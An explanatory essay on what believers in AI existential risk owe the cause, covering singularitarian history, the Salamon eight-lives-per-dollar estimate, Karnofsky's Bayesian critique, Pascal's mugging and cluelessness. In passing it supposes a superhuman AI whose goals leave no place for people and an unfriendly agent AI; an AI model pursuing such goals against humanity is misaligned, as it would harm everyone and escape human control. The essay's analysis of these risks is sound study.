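# What individuals owe to a cause such as AI risk, and how to weigh personal action against institutional work

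## What it means to take up a cause such as AI risk

Advanced artificial intelligence may pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Most writing on the subject is about whether it does, and what engineers or governments could do about it. A smaller body of work, much of it on internet forums, is about what people who already believe in the risk are obliged to do, such as give money, change careers, resign from a job or join a protest. It also covers how much of their lives they owe to the cause, and whether one person's effort matters much compared with institutional work, meaning action through or on lasting organisations, laws and rules. Philosophers have mostly studied such questions with famine and rescue in mind. The questions are harder to answer for AI risk, because believers think the stakes are enormous but nobody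 knows with much confidence which actions help.

### The singularity and its partisans

From about 2000 to 2012, people who worried about AI risk usually spoke of the singularity, the hypothesised point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had described it as "a place where extrapolation breaks down". Singularity risk was the danger that this transition would go wrong, typically because the first superhuman machine had goals that left no place for people. Many of the people who worried about the singularity also hoped for it.

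Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In January 2013, it dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but kept its mission. MIRI (2013) explained that it had sold its conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the university. Researchers had also told the staff that they could feel awkward working under a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". People now speak of AI risk, or of the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a July 2026 warning from the nonprofit AI Futures Project as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040.

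The older vocabulary still matters because one of its words, "singularitarian", came to require action. Mark Plus coined the word, according to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*. (LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist community, people who try to reason by explicit probabilities and correct their own biases.) At first it covered anyone who advocated the idea that technology would bring a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, narrowed it to "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He also graded levels of action: helping when an opportunity turns up rated 25 per cent, looking for opportunities 50, and planning and creating them 80. Yudkowsky acknowledged that many singularitarians were then just waiting for something to do, but he required them at least to be willing to act.

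Yudkowsky treated activism as one of four principles that were part of the definition of a singularitarian. He gave another principle, Independence, a looser status and warned that it might reflect his own philosophy more than anyone else's. Under it, being a singularitarian is "a personal, not a communal, decision". If every other singularitarian died in a trucking accident, the last one would carry on. Yudkowsky imagined Alice, who gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Carol, whom Bob hires to carry it out. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, since each is only using the others to reach a goal that all of them hold separately. On this view, an organisation may be useful but has no "real moral force". Yudkowsky still plainly expected organisations to do much of the work, since he looked forward in the same document to the creation of the Singularity Institute.

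The direction of the work has aged worst. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought humanity's best chance lay in creating the singularity as fast as possible. He argued that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would mean that people now living would die of old age, and the coercion needed to enforce it would drive research towards rogue states and terrorists. By 2025, according to the summary of their book in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were calling for a global ban on advanced AI and regarded its arrival as almost certain doom. Anyone who had faithfully followed the *Principles* since 2000 would have spent those years hastening what Yudkowsky came to dread, so wholehearted commitment did not protect people from working in the wrong direction.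 Yudkowsky did warn in the *Principles* that the end does not justify the means, because the end so often fails to materialise and human beings cannot trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards.

### "Why are you not doing more?"

*What are YOU doing against risks from AI?*, a LessWrong post written some time before the institute changed its name, held the institute's supporters to something like the activist standard. The poster noted that comments announcing a donation to the institute got fifty or more upvotes, and that 180 people had voted for "unfriendly" AI as the most fearsome risk, and asked why supporters were not doing everything they could.

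Some readers called the poster a troll, but others answered. One had sent money and raised a son "dedicated to saving the world". Another had thought seriously about moving to San Francisco to be near the work but, persuaded by the researcher Carl Shulman's arguments, chose to succeed in another field first and then direct resources to the problem. A third expected to earn well and meant to give at least 10 per cent of their income. This person considered direct research extremely important but wrote that "it doesn't excite me". Several confessed to weakness of will, which the forum called by its Greek name, akrasia. The commenter whom the poster had cited as doing a lot blamed laziness and a form of depression that shows itself as apathy.

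Other readers had doubts. One did nothing, reasoning that every argument for a course of action had an equally plausible argument against it, so the expected payoff was very low however terrible a bad AI might be. Another thought it more dangerous not to have a superintelligence than to have one, and regretted not doing enough to bring it about. A third was still gathering information and did not expect a donation to achieve much.

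A couple of dozen volunteers on one forum cannot show how common any of these reasons was, but the charge of inconsistency fits only some of them. Some people lack the willpower to do what they think they should. The doubters were acting on their beliefs, and so was the reader who put a career first, unless the career was an excuse.

This kind of belief affects people very differently. In another LessWrong post, *What To Do*, a believer felt that fully accepting the importance of the research would take away "the things we value and need", and that anything that neither advanced the work nor earned money for it was something to overcome. Yudkowsky had reported the opposite, that working to end all the world's suffering removed the ordinary guilt of living comfortably in a rich country.

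### Duty, ideal and calculation

Whether the believer in *What To Do* was right to feel so bound depends on the limits of beneficence, the duty to help others rather than merely not harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* places helpful acts on a continuum. Helping a stranger with a mild disability through a heavy door is near one end. Rescuing somebody at no severe danger to oneself is further along, but most people still count it as a duty. Heroic sacrifice is at the far end, and failing to make it is no moral defect. Such acts are supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required. The modern discussion of them goes back to a 1958 article by the philosopher J. O. Urmson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) recounts, and its standard example is the soldier who throws himself on a live grenade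 to save others.

Philosophers disagree about how far the duty to help others extends. Bernard Gert held that, outside special roles such as a doctor's, people have no general duty to help, only a duty not to cause harm. Peter Singer asks the well-off to give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieves. An influential intermediate view holds that I must help someone who faces serious loss if my action, alone or as part of a joint effort, is necessary to prevent the loss and likely to succeed, if it brings me no significant risk, cost or burden, and if the benefit outweighs any small burden on me.

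If the danger from AI is real, the loss is as serious as any could be, so it meets that part of the formula. The "necessary" and "likely" conditions are harder to meet. No single donor or programmer is clearly necessary to preventing a catastrophe, and few could honestly say that their contribution will probably prevent one. The formula allows for joint effort, but that creates a duty only if there is a joint effort that is itself likely to work. So a person may accept everything the pessimists claim about AI and still, on this account, have no strict obligation to do anything in particular about it. Those who feel obliged usually reason from expected value instead.

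Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* gives the example of a rescue effort with a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 people, so its expected value is 10 lives. (80,000 Hours gives career advice and is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given time or money.) If another crew would go should this one stay at home, and would have an 8 per cent chance of saving the same 100 people, the expected number saved without the first crew is already 8. The first crew's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if it acts and what would have happened otherwise, is therefore 2 lives.

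A person's counterfactual impact can be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured man but damages his spine, when he would have recovered fully in the paramedics' care. By the same reasoning, people in supporting roles deserve more credit, and an assistant who saves a researcher a tenth of her time has a tenth of her impact, since what matters is that the good gets done, not who does it.

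Expected value has critics even as a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls a close relative, expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, but lists four major challenges to it, including unbounded value and imprecise probabilities, both of which AI risk involves. 80,000 Hours itself warns that explicit estimates can be wildly wrong, and generally advises against careers that do harm, even when the expected benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

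### Why the stakes look so large

The unbounded value comes largely from *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The stars within reach could support vastly more lives than the Earth can, and their energy is draining away unused, so every year of delay in settling them forfeits a huge number of possible lives. If those lives matter as much as the lives of people today, that is a great loss. Extinction would be a far greater one, because a delay forfeits only a slice of a future that may last for billions of years, while extinction forfeits all of it. If the usable future is a billion years long, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as starting 10 million years sooner. Reducing the risk therefore takes priority over settling space sooner, and even a minute reduction, multiplied by so many possible lives, outweighs almost any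 other good a person could do. Writers who cite the paper now typically use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out, though Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay.

The argument depends heavily on counting people who do not yet exist. In 2026 Bostrom did the calculation for only those already alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence which went well would raise that to 1,400 by ending ageing. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching it raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If it raised their remaining years only to 60, the limit would drop to 33 per cent. Once the model includes safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, the best delay, if any, is usually a single-digit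 number of years.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called this kind of position "abhorrent" in present circumstances and said Bostrom's paper came as a shock to those who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. The paper does not retract his 2003 argument, since it leaves the analysis that includes future generations for another time. But it returns to an idea from the *Principles*, where Yudkowsky gave 150,000 deaths a day as a reason to press on. Bostrom's figure is 170,000. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still work in opposite directions because they disagree about whether possible people count.

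### Real, near, and within my power

Commitment to a cause such as AI risk depends on three separate beliefs: that the risk is real, that it is near, and that one's own actions reduce it. People often argue for one of these and assume the other two.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Ben Goertzel argued against the strong form of the belief that the risk is real. Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI, granted that it carried risks, perhaps existential ones, but had found no clear logical argument for the institute's much stronger claim. People have also always disagreed about how near the risk is. As late as 2012, Goertzel and a co-author argued that progress was slow enough for ethical thinking to keep up. By contrast, a proposal to hold superintelligence back until 2040 makes sense only to people who expect it before then.

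Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, wrote the best-known challenge to the assumption that one's own act helps. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that the institute's argument for the value of its work seemed "both wrong and poorly argued", and GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Such opinions can change. By July 2022 the institute, since renamed MIRI, had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky helped to found.

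To see how the beliefs combine, suppose a researcher puts the chance that AI would kill everyone at 10 per cent, the chance that the danger arrives while her work can still affect it at 50 per cent, and the share of the danger that her work removes at one in a million. These are invented numbers, but multiplied together they give one in 20 million, which with eight billion people alive comes to 400 lives saved in expectation. The first two figures are probabilities and can't fall below zero, but the third can be negative, because her work might add to the danger. If it adds a millionth, she causes 400 deaths in expectation, and that number is higher the more likely she thinks it is that the risk is real and near.

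In *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, surveyed the options and found that specialists disagreed over whether to regulate AI and whether it would be safer to build it sooner or later. Even the mild proposal to warn AI researchers about the danger drew an objection. A commenter suggested that researchers would hear that general AI was both dangerous and very powerful, disbelieve the danger because it went against their expectations, and work harder to achieve the power.

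### Four routes

A person who holds all three beliefs can give money, work at a company that builds the technology, join or start an outside organization, or protest. *The mind-killer*, another LessWrong post, warns that if every farmer quit to study AI, everyone would starve, and that for many people the best contribution may be an ordinary job that keeps society running.

Organised protest came late. In 2012 Muehlhauser knew of no group pushing to regulate or ban general AI, and doubted that supporters of a ban could overcome the opposing economic and military incentives. Today PauseAI's *Take action* lists things ordinary people can do, from talking to friends to handing out flyers.

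Outside organizations have existed since the Singularity Institute, and some now reach senior officials. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal with five others, used to work at OpenAI. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier essay, *AI 2027*. Few individuals could get that kind of access to the White House alone, though it is still short of a change in policy.

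Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. Their employees can study those models directly and argue for caution where decisions are made. But they may also be helping to build the technology they fear, and some resigned over this in 2026.

Giving money requires the least change in how a person lives, and the early movement recommended it to nearly everyone. *So You Want to Save the World* said that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers would have to save the world, and that most other people could best help by donating to an organisation that employed them. A high-school senior who commented on Muehlhauser's guide was also leaning towards donating, but could not decide between AI risk and health programmes in poor countries. The health charities could put a dollar figure on each life they saved, but the student had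 found no way to calculate whether a donation reduced AI risk at all.

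## A donor's calculation: eight lives saved per dollar

The kind of estimate that student wanted did exist. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute closed the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit with a back-of-the-envelope calculation that research on AI risk saved about eight lives per dollar. At the time, good estimates for health charities in poor countries were around $1,000 per life saved. If both figures were right, a dollar given to AI risk research would save as many lives as $8,000 given to a health charity, which would make the student's choice easy.

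### How Salamon got there

Salamon multiplied her estimates of four probabilities: an 80 per cent chance that somebody builds advanced AI before humanity dies of something else, an 80 per cent chance that such an AI would kill everyone, a 40 per cent chance that people would manage to build safeguards, and a 30 per cent chance that work already under way would make the difference.

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0768

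The 7 per cent used in the talk is the chance that AI arrives, would have killed everyone, and doesn't because of research now in progress. With about 7 billion people alive, that comes to 490 million lives. A sceptical reporter blogging from the hall for The New Atlantis (2009) guessed that the figure meant a 7 per cent chance of the world ending, but on Salamon's figures that chance was 64 per cent without safeguards.

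Salamon then divided the lives saved by the cost: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." A reader quoted this line, from twelve and a half minutes into the talk, under a fundraising appeal from the Singularity Institute (2011). The same point appeared on a slide. At eight lives per dollar, saving 490 million lives would cost about $61 million. She also gave a rate of 800 lives for half a day of a person's time. Together, the two rates value half a day at $100 and a 250-day working year at $50,000, so $61 million would pay for about 1,200 years of work. The quotation includes both rates but not the $61 million total, which follows from them only if she spread the full 490 million lives over the full cost.

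The figure of eight lives per dollar is an average. A donor wants to know what one more dollar does, which could be much more than the average if the field is short of money, or much less if it is short of ideas or people. The estimate also covered AI risk research in general, though Salamon ended by asking the audience to fund the institute. By 2013, critics were quoting her as having promised eight lives per dollar given to it.

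Some donors took the estimate of eight lives saved per dollar seriously. The institute's 2011 appeal aimed to raise up to $250,000, half of it in matching funds. At Salamon's rate, that would save two million people. One reader, Peter Wildeford, called eight lives "an awful, awful lot" for a dollar and wrote that the institute would get his money if the claim was true. Another reader thought any back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that was probably wrong.

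Salamon had told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and guesses, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said that the bargain seemed robust. She had discussed it with many people, and even if AI arrived gradually, the figure might fall only about tenfold. In 2013 Muehlhauser, the institute's director, said he did not think the estimate was anywhere near that robust. Salamon agreed, saying the issue looked more complicated to her than in 2009. Her estimate of what a donation achieved was lower, though still high, and she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

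It is easy to see why she had thought so. Halving all four probabilities cuts the estimate sixteenfold, to half a life per dollar. That is still 500 times as many lives per dollar as the health charity saves, so a sceptic could not reverse the comparison by quibbling with the inputs.

That same feature makes mistakes hard to notice. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another forum post, assumes a 10 per cent risk from AI and supposes that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30 per cent of researchers who did not yet take safety seriously but could be won over. The post calculates that each dollar would cut the risk by three in a billion and save "a little over two" lives, a number its author immediately suspected was too large. But three in a billion times 7 billion people is 21. The error is easy to miss because two lives per dollar and 21 look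 equally strange. If a health charity's cost per life were out by a factor of ten, somebody who knew the price of mosquito nets would probably spot it.

### Karnofsky's objection

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the institute offered donors a strong opportunity to do good. It bothered him that arguments for such charities depended so little on facts. To him they sounded equally good whatever the proposal was and whoever would carry it out.

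A year later, Karnofsky gave a general reason in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to multiplying guesses together and acting on the product as if it were the true value, not to maximising expected value itself. Suppose I can certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but I make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If I took the guess literally, I would have to let the child drown and put the $1,000 towards research. Karnofsky added that if donors reasoned this way, charities would have a strong incentive to announce high-value programmes and then disclose nothing about their progress.

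He explained the remedy using restaurant reviews. One restaurant has three reviews, all five stars, and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate gets the same result by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. By that method, the restaurant with three perfect reviews scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or 3.97, and the one with 200 reviews scores 4.70.

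The imaginary reviews are a crude prior, meaning what one believed before seeing the evidence. Dario Amodei worked out the version for charities. Let θ be the true value of a donation. Before looking at any estimate, the donor's beliefs about θ follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*. The estimate *x* equals θ plus a random error, also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves, so the updated belief is proportional to

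exp[ −(θ − m)²/2t² − (x − θ)²/2s² ]

This is another normal curve, and its mean lies at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero. There (θ − m)/t² equals (x − θ)/s², and solving for θ gives

posterior mean = (s²m + t²x)/(s² + t²)

The donor's updated belief is a weighted average of their prior belief and the new estimate, with more weight on the prior when the estimate is rougher. Karnofsky set the prior's mean, *m*, to 0 and its standard deviation, *t*, to 1, so 0 stands for an ordinary donation and 1 for a donation one standard deviation better. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 gives an updated value of 5. The same estimate with an error of 10 gives 10/101, or about 0.1, so it should barely change the donor's belief, even though it is equally unbiased.

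Karnofsky then supposed that the error grows with the estimate, as it tends to when people guess at very large effects. If a claimed value of *X* comes with an error of *X*, the formula gives X/(X² + 1). This peaks at one half when *X* is 1, and beyond that a bigger claim is worth less. A claim of 100 is worth about 0.01.

More evidence raises the ceiling, as Karnofsky showed in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. If *K* independent estimates are equally rough and agree, the error shrinks by a factor of the square root of *K* and the result becomes KX/(X² + K), which peaks at half the square root of *K*. Four estimates can lift a charity to 1, and a hundred can lift it to 5. But formal estimates of the same charity usually aren't independent, because they share background data and simplifying assumptions, so it counts for little that Salamon had discussed her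 chain of probabilities with many people. Karnofsky recommended checking a charity's story from as many angles as possible, more like an investigative journalist than an accountant.

A related reason to mark down the best-looking option is the optimizer's curse. If a hundred charities are equally good and somebody estimates each one fairly but roughly, the highest estimate is almost certainly too high. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's post in connection with the curse, though Karnofsky did not use the term. A person who surveys every cause in the world and picks the one with the highest estimate is very exposed to this error.

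### The reply: everything depends on the prior

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to both of Karnofsky's posts, accepts the logic and illustrates it with an imaginary Center for Inventing Metawidgets. There is a 49.99% chance that metawidgets do not exist and a donation returns nothing, a 50% chance that they are mildly useful and it returns 1, and a 0.01% chance that they cure lung cancer and it returns 100. Mild usefulness contributes 0.5 to the expected value and the cure contributes 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1.

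Now someone does a study that finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. It reports 100. The chance of that result is two in three if 100 is the truth (a half, plus a third of the other half) and one in six if it isn't, so the spectacular return becomes four times as likely relative to the others. The modest return still contributes more to the donation's expected value, by a ratio of 50 to 4, and the total has risen only from 0.51 to about 0.54.

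But the verdict depends on the donor's starting estimate of one chance in 10,000. If the donor had started with a chance better than about 1 in 800, the same study would have put the cancer cure ahead. Karnofsky's own examples start from much lower odds than the metawidget example does. On a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0, so a donor who held that prior would have effectively ruled out extraordinary charities before looking at any.

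Carl Shulman had raised a similar objection in the comments under GiveWell's second post. Vaccinating children in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A normal prior puts the chance of a charity seven standard deviations above the mean at one in hundreds of billions, so anyone with that prior could not believe, even with hindsight, that the smallpox vaccine did much more good than an average donation. Shulman also argued that if humanity has a long future, anything that prevents extinction, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, is immensely cost-effective. Ruling out immensely cost-effective charities would therefore imply that humanity is doomed, which a theory of giving should not be able to show.

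Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold a normal prior about lives saved. He thought a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, was quite defensible and that his conclusions would broadly hold under it. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that even a log-normal prior made huge successes too unlikely, and that it gave no probability to charities doing harm.

Under a log-normal prior, AI research can look far better than the $1,000-a-life health charity or only about as good. Salamon's estimate makes it 8,000 times as good, but suppose that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. One donor thinks research of this sort is typically about as good as the health charity, give or take a factor of ten. Applying the formula to the logarithms gives a median of 6 times as good as the health charity. The average, which is the expected value,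 is about 50 times as good because a log-normal curve has a long upper tail. A second donor thinks such research is typically a hundred times worse than the health charity but agrees with the first about everything else, which brings the average down to 1.3. These priors are invented, but reasonable people could hold either.

Karnofsky defended his low prior by arguing from experience that a great many actions in history must have looked enormously valuable in rough calculations, and that few of them proved to be. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* answers that a handful of failures is only moderate evidence against a plan that was given at most, say, a 10 per cent chance of success. It adds that if Salamon's estimate is either right or worthless, the health charity wins only when the chance that she is right is below roughly 1 in 10,000, even counting only people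 now alive, and very few people are entitled to that much confidence in anything. A donor who applies the full adjustment may also be counting the same scepticism twice, if Salamon had already lowered her guesses because the answer looked too good.

I find the reply convincing against the normal prior, and much less so as a reason to donate.

Its test covers the cases where the estimate is right or worthless, but not the case where the work does harm. Ian Turner, a reader of GiveWell's 2010 post, had already asked what would follow if a charity trying to reduce the risk of extinction ended up causing extinction.

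### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky also called what he feared "Pascal's mugging", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies belief in God. In a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a probability the victim gives it, the stranger can name a number of people large enough to make paying the better bet. Under Karnofsky's formula, naming a larger number doesn't help the mugger. A claim of *X* is worth just under 1/*X*, so a threat against a hundred people should count for less than a threat against one.

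The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued with him about this in the comments on the 2010 post. In some swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, yet nobody considers voting there a Pascal's mugging. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million people in expectation, which Beckstead thought more important than a good election result. He concluded that paying for a 1 in 10 million chance of that cut isn't a mugging either. Such a chance is equivalent to lowering the risk by one in a billion. Beckstead believed a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that reduction, while Salamon's figures imply that a single dollar does.

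Karnofsky answered that small probabilities did not trouble him, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. He used "mugging" for cases where he had no sense of the probability at all, only a story without serious empirical grounding, and could not come up with a number low enough to dismiss it. He felt this way about the institute's chance of success. Beckstead replied that people can often set a lower bound on a probability they cannot estimate. For example, he said, someone who knows little about copper may still be sure that the chance of a boom in 30 years is better than 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky could not set a lower bound for the institute, but he granted that anyone who confidently put its chances above 0.01 per cent should reach a different conclusion.

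Yudkowsky also denied that work on AI risk was a Pascal's mugging. If a whole effort has a fair chance of success, each contributor's share of that chance is tiny only because there are many contributors. Dividing Salamon's 7 per cent among 61 million dollars gives each dollar about one chance in 875 million, but the donor is joining a project that will quite possibly work. Yudkowsky refused to act on chances below 1 in 2,000, and no ordinary donor's share would meet that limit. To fit his point about shares, the limit has to apply to the whole project, whose 7 per cent chance is well above it. Karnofsky doubted that anybody had good grounds for the 7 per cent.

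### How small a chance is too small?

Some philosophers have since defended accepting gambles at very long odds, at least in principle. Their view, called fanaticism, is that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, there is some prize large enough to make the gamble better. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argued that rejecting this view has worse implications than it first appears. He considered a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to win than the one before but with a vastly larger prize. Somebody who thinks each step is an improvement, and who ranks options consistently, must prefer the last gamble to the first. To avoid this, they have to say that at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Wilkinson also argued that opponents of fanaticism can find their choices depending on events they cannot affect, such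 as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, so a donor might need to study archaeology before choosing a charity.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Teruji Thomas used the same kind of series to pose a problem for every theory of value. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then for one that gives a hundred years with 99.9 per cent of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life with a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10²¹, so the holder will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas concluded that a theory of value must be reckless and accept the swaps, be timid and at some point refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability,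 or give up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They found all three options hard to accept.

A donor who believes Salamon's inputs can ignore this dispute, because 7 per cent is not a tiny probability and 7 billion is not an astronomical number of people. The dispute matters far more to donors who think the chance of success is very small but give anyway because astronomical waste makes the stakes so large.

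### What later dangers do to the prize

David Thorstad has argued that the value at stake is usually much smaller than those donors suppose. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction in each century. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future, summed over all centuries, is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

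Suppose people now cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. Getting through it yields this century's value and that of all later centuries, worth *v*/*r* in expectation. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Even eliminating this century's risk (*f* = 1) is worth only one extra century, because humanity still faces the same risk in the next.

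In this model, the higher the risk per century, the less any fixed reduction is worth, although pessimists about risk usually assume that high risk makes safety work more valuable. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, cutting it by one percentage point this century adds five years to humanity's expected future. If the risk is 2 per cent, the same cut adds 50 years. Bostrom estimated 10 million years for a cut of that size because he assumed that humanity, if it survived, would last a billion years.

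The astronomical figures return if the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, the future after surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries in expectation, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100 centuries. People who believe in AI risk have a particular reason to expect such a fall. Muehlhauser argued in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that a superintelligence with humane goals could prevent every other existential catastrophe, and might secure a good future for several billion years. Thorstad argues that the astronomical case needs such a claim and that its defenders have to justify it. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but doubts that it could eliminate all other dangers should value the distant future at far less than Bostrom did. This doesn't affect Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar,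 because she counted only people alive at the time, most of whom won't live into later centuries.

### Not knowing whether an act helps

In his model, Thorstad assumes that the donor's money lowers the risk. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), asked what to do when nobody can tell whether an act makes the long-run future better or worse. This uncertainty is often harmless. Helping someone across a road may delay a driver by a second and change which children are born years later, leading to the birth of a tyrant or a great scientist. But there is no more reason to expect the tyrant from helping than from not helping, so the possibilities cancel out and the choice can rest on the small, certain benefit.

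Greaves thought other cases were much harder, and called the problem they pose complex cluelessness. Saving children from malaria, for example, may change the size of a country's population. There are serious arguments that it will raise the population and that it will lower it, and that a larger population is good or bad for the long run. These arguments do not mirror each other, so there is no reason to think that the effects cancel, and the effects are plausibly larger than the direct benefit.

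Research on AI risk has the same difficulty, but more severely, because work meant to prevent a catastrophe could also help cause it. A paper that makes AI more controllable may also make it more useful and speed up its development. Karnofsky thought that any general AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal, which the institute hoped to make possible, would be extraordinarily dangerous. Yudkowsky later came to dread the work he had once urged.

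Anthony DiGiovanni took the argument further in a 2025 series of essays on unawareness. People deciding how to improve the whole future haven't thought of most of the consequences of their actions. They therefore cannot honestly give each outcome a single probability, only a wide range, and across that range an act's expected value varies from very good to very bad. DiGiovanni concluded that impartial concern for all consequences then gives no reason to prefer one act to another. Adding a best guess at the end doesn't solve the donor's problem, because the guess would be arbitrary and, with such large stakes, would determine the result.

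DiGiovanni's argument is a stronger challenge to Salamon's method than Karnofsky's was, because Karnofsky's adjustment moves an extreme estimate towards the ordinary, while DiGiovanni's argument leaves no estimate to adjust. But it doesn't support keeping the money or giving to the health charity either, since the charity's effects on the distant future are just as obscure. A donor could respond by setting aside unforeseeable consequences and acting on the foreseeable ones. That favours mosquito nets if AI research has few foreseeable benefits, or the research if the donor thinks the danger is near enough for its effects to show within a few decades.

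### From GiveWell to Anthropic

The dispute between GiveWell and the institute soon moved away from formulas. In an exchange that Open Philanthropy (2011) later put online, GiveWell said it agreed with many of the institute's most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk. GiveWell was wondering whether to tell the institute's existing donors that it was, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold", which they should keep funding, or a "sell". The institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors.

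In his 2012 critique of the institute's actual plan, Karnofsky warned of the danger of AI built to pursue a "Friendly" goal. He also complained that the institute neglected the difference between a tool, which works out an answer and shows it to a person, and an agent, which acts on its own. He thought a tool might be much safer. He said he could not make a tight case that the institute's work had low or negative value, because its arguments were too vague to rebut.

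In his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that many of the criticisms of how it had been run were fair, and said he had begun to fix both problems before Karnofsky wrote. But he defended the institute's plan. Making AI friendly was very hard, but in his view failing to try almost guaranteed an unfriendly one, and designing a safe tool would need the same experts. He also thought the institute could do things that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had the university's prestige but also its rules, could not, such as hiring people with unusual backgrounds. He said that if a better organisation came along, the institute should probably close and send its donors there.

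That argument was more useful to a donor than Salamon's multiplication. It concerned what the staff would do, whether others could do it better and how anyone would find out, and people can change their minds about these questions when they learn something new.

In a 2014 conversation about existential risk with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky still preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks and resisted sharply separating extinction from other catastrophes. By 2016 he was writing that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy, which he led, made it a priority. Coverage Critic mentions that by 2019 Muehlhauser was working for him there as a senior research analyst.

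He could do this without abandoning his 2011 argument. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes a view that people should hesitate more to act when they are less certain of the reasoning behind the act, even if the final probability is the same. On that view, or on the formula with *K*, the case for a cause is stronger when it rests on evidence from several sources rather than on one calculation. By 2016 there was more such evidence, from progress in machine learning and from researchers with no tie to the institute.

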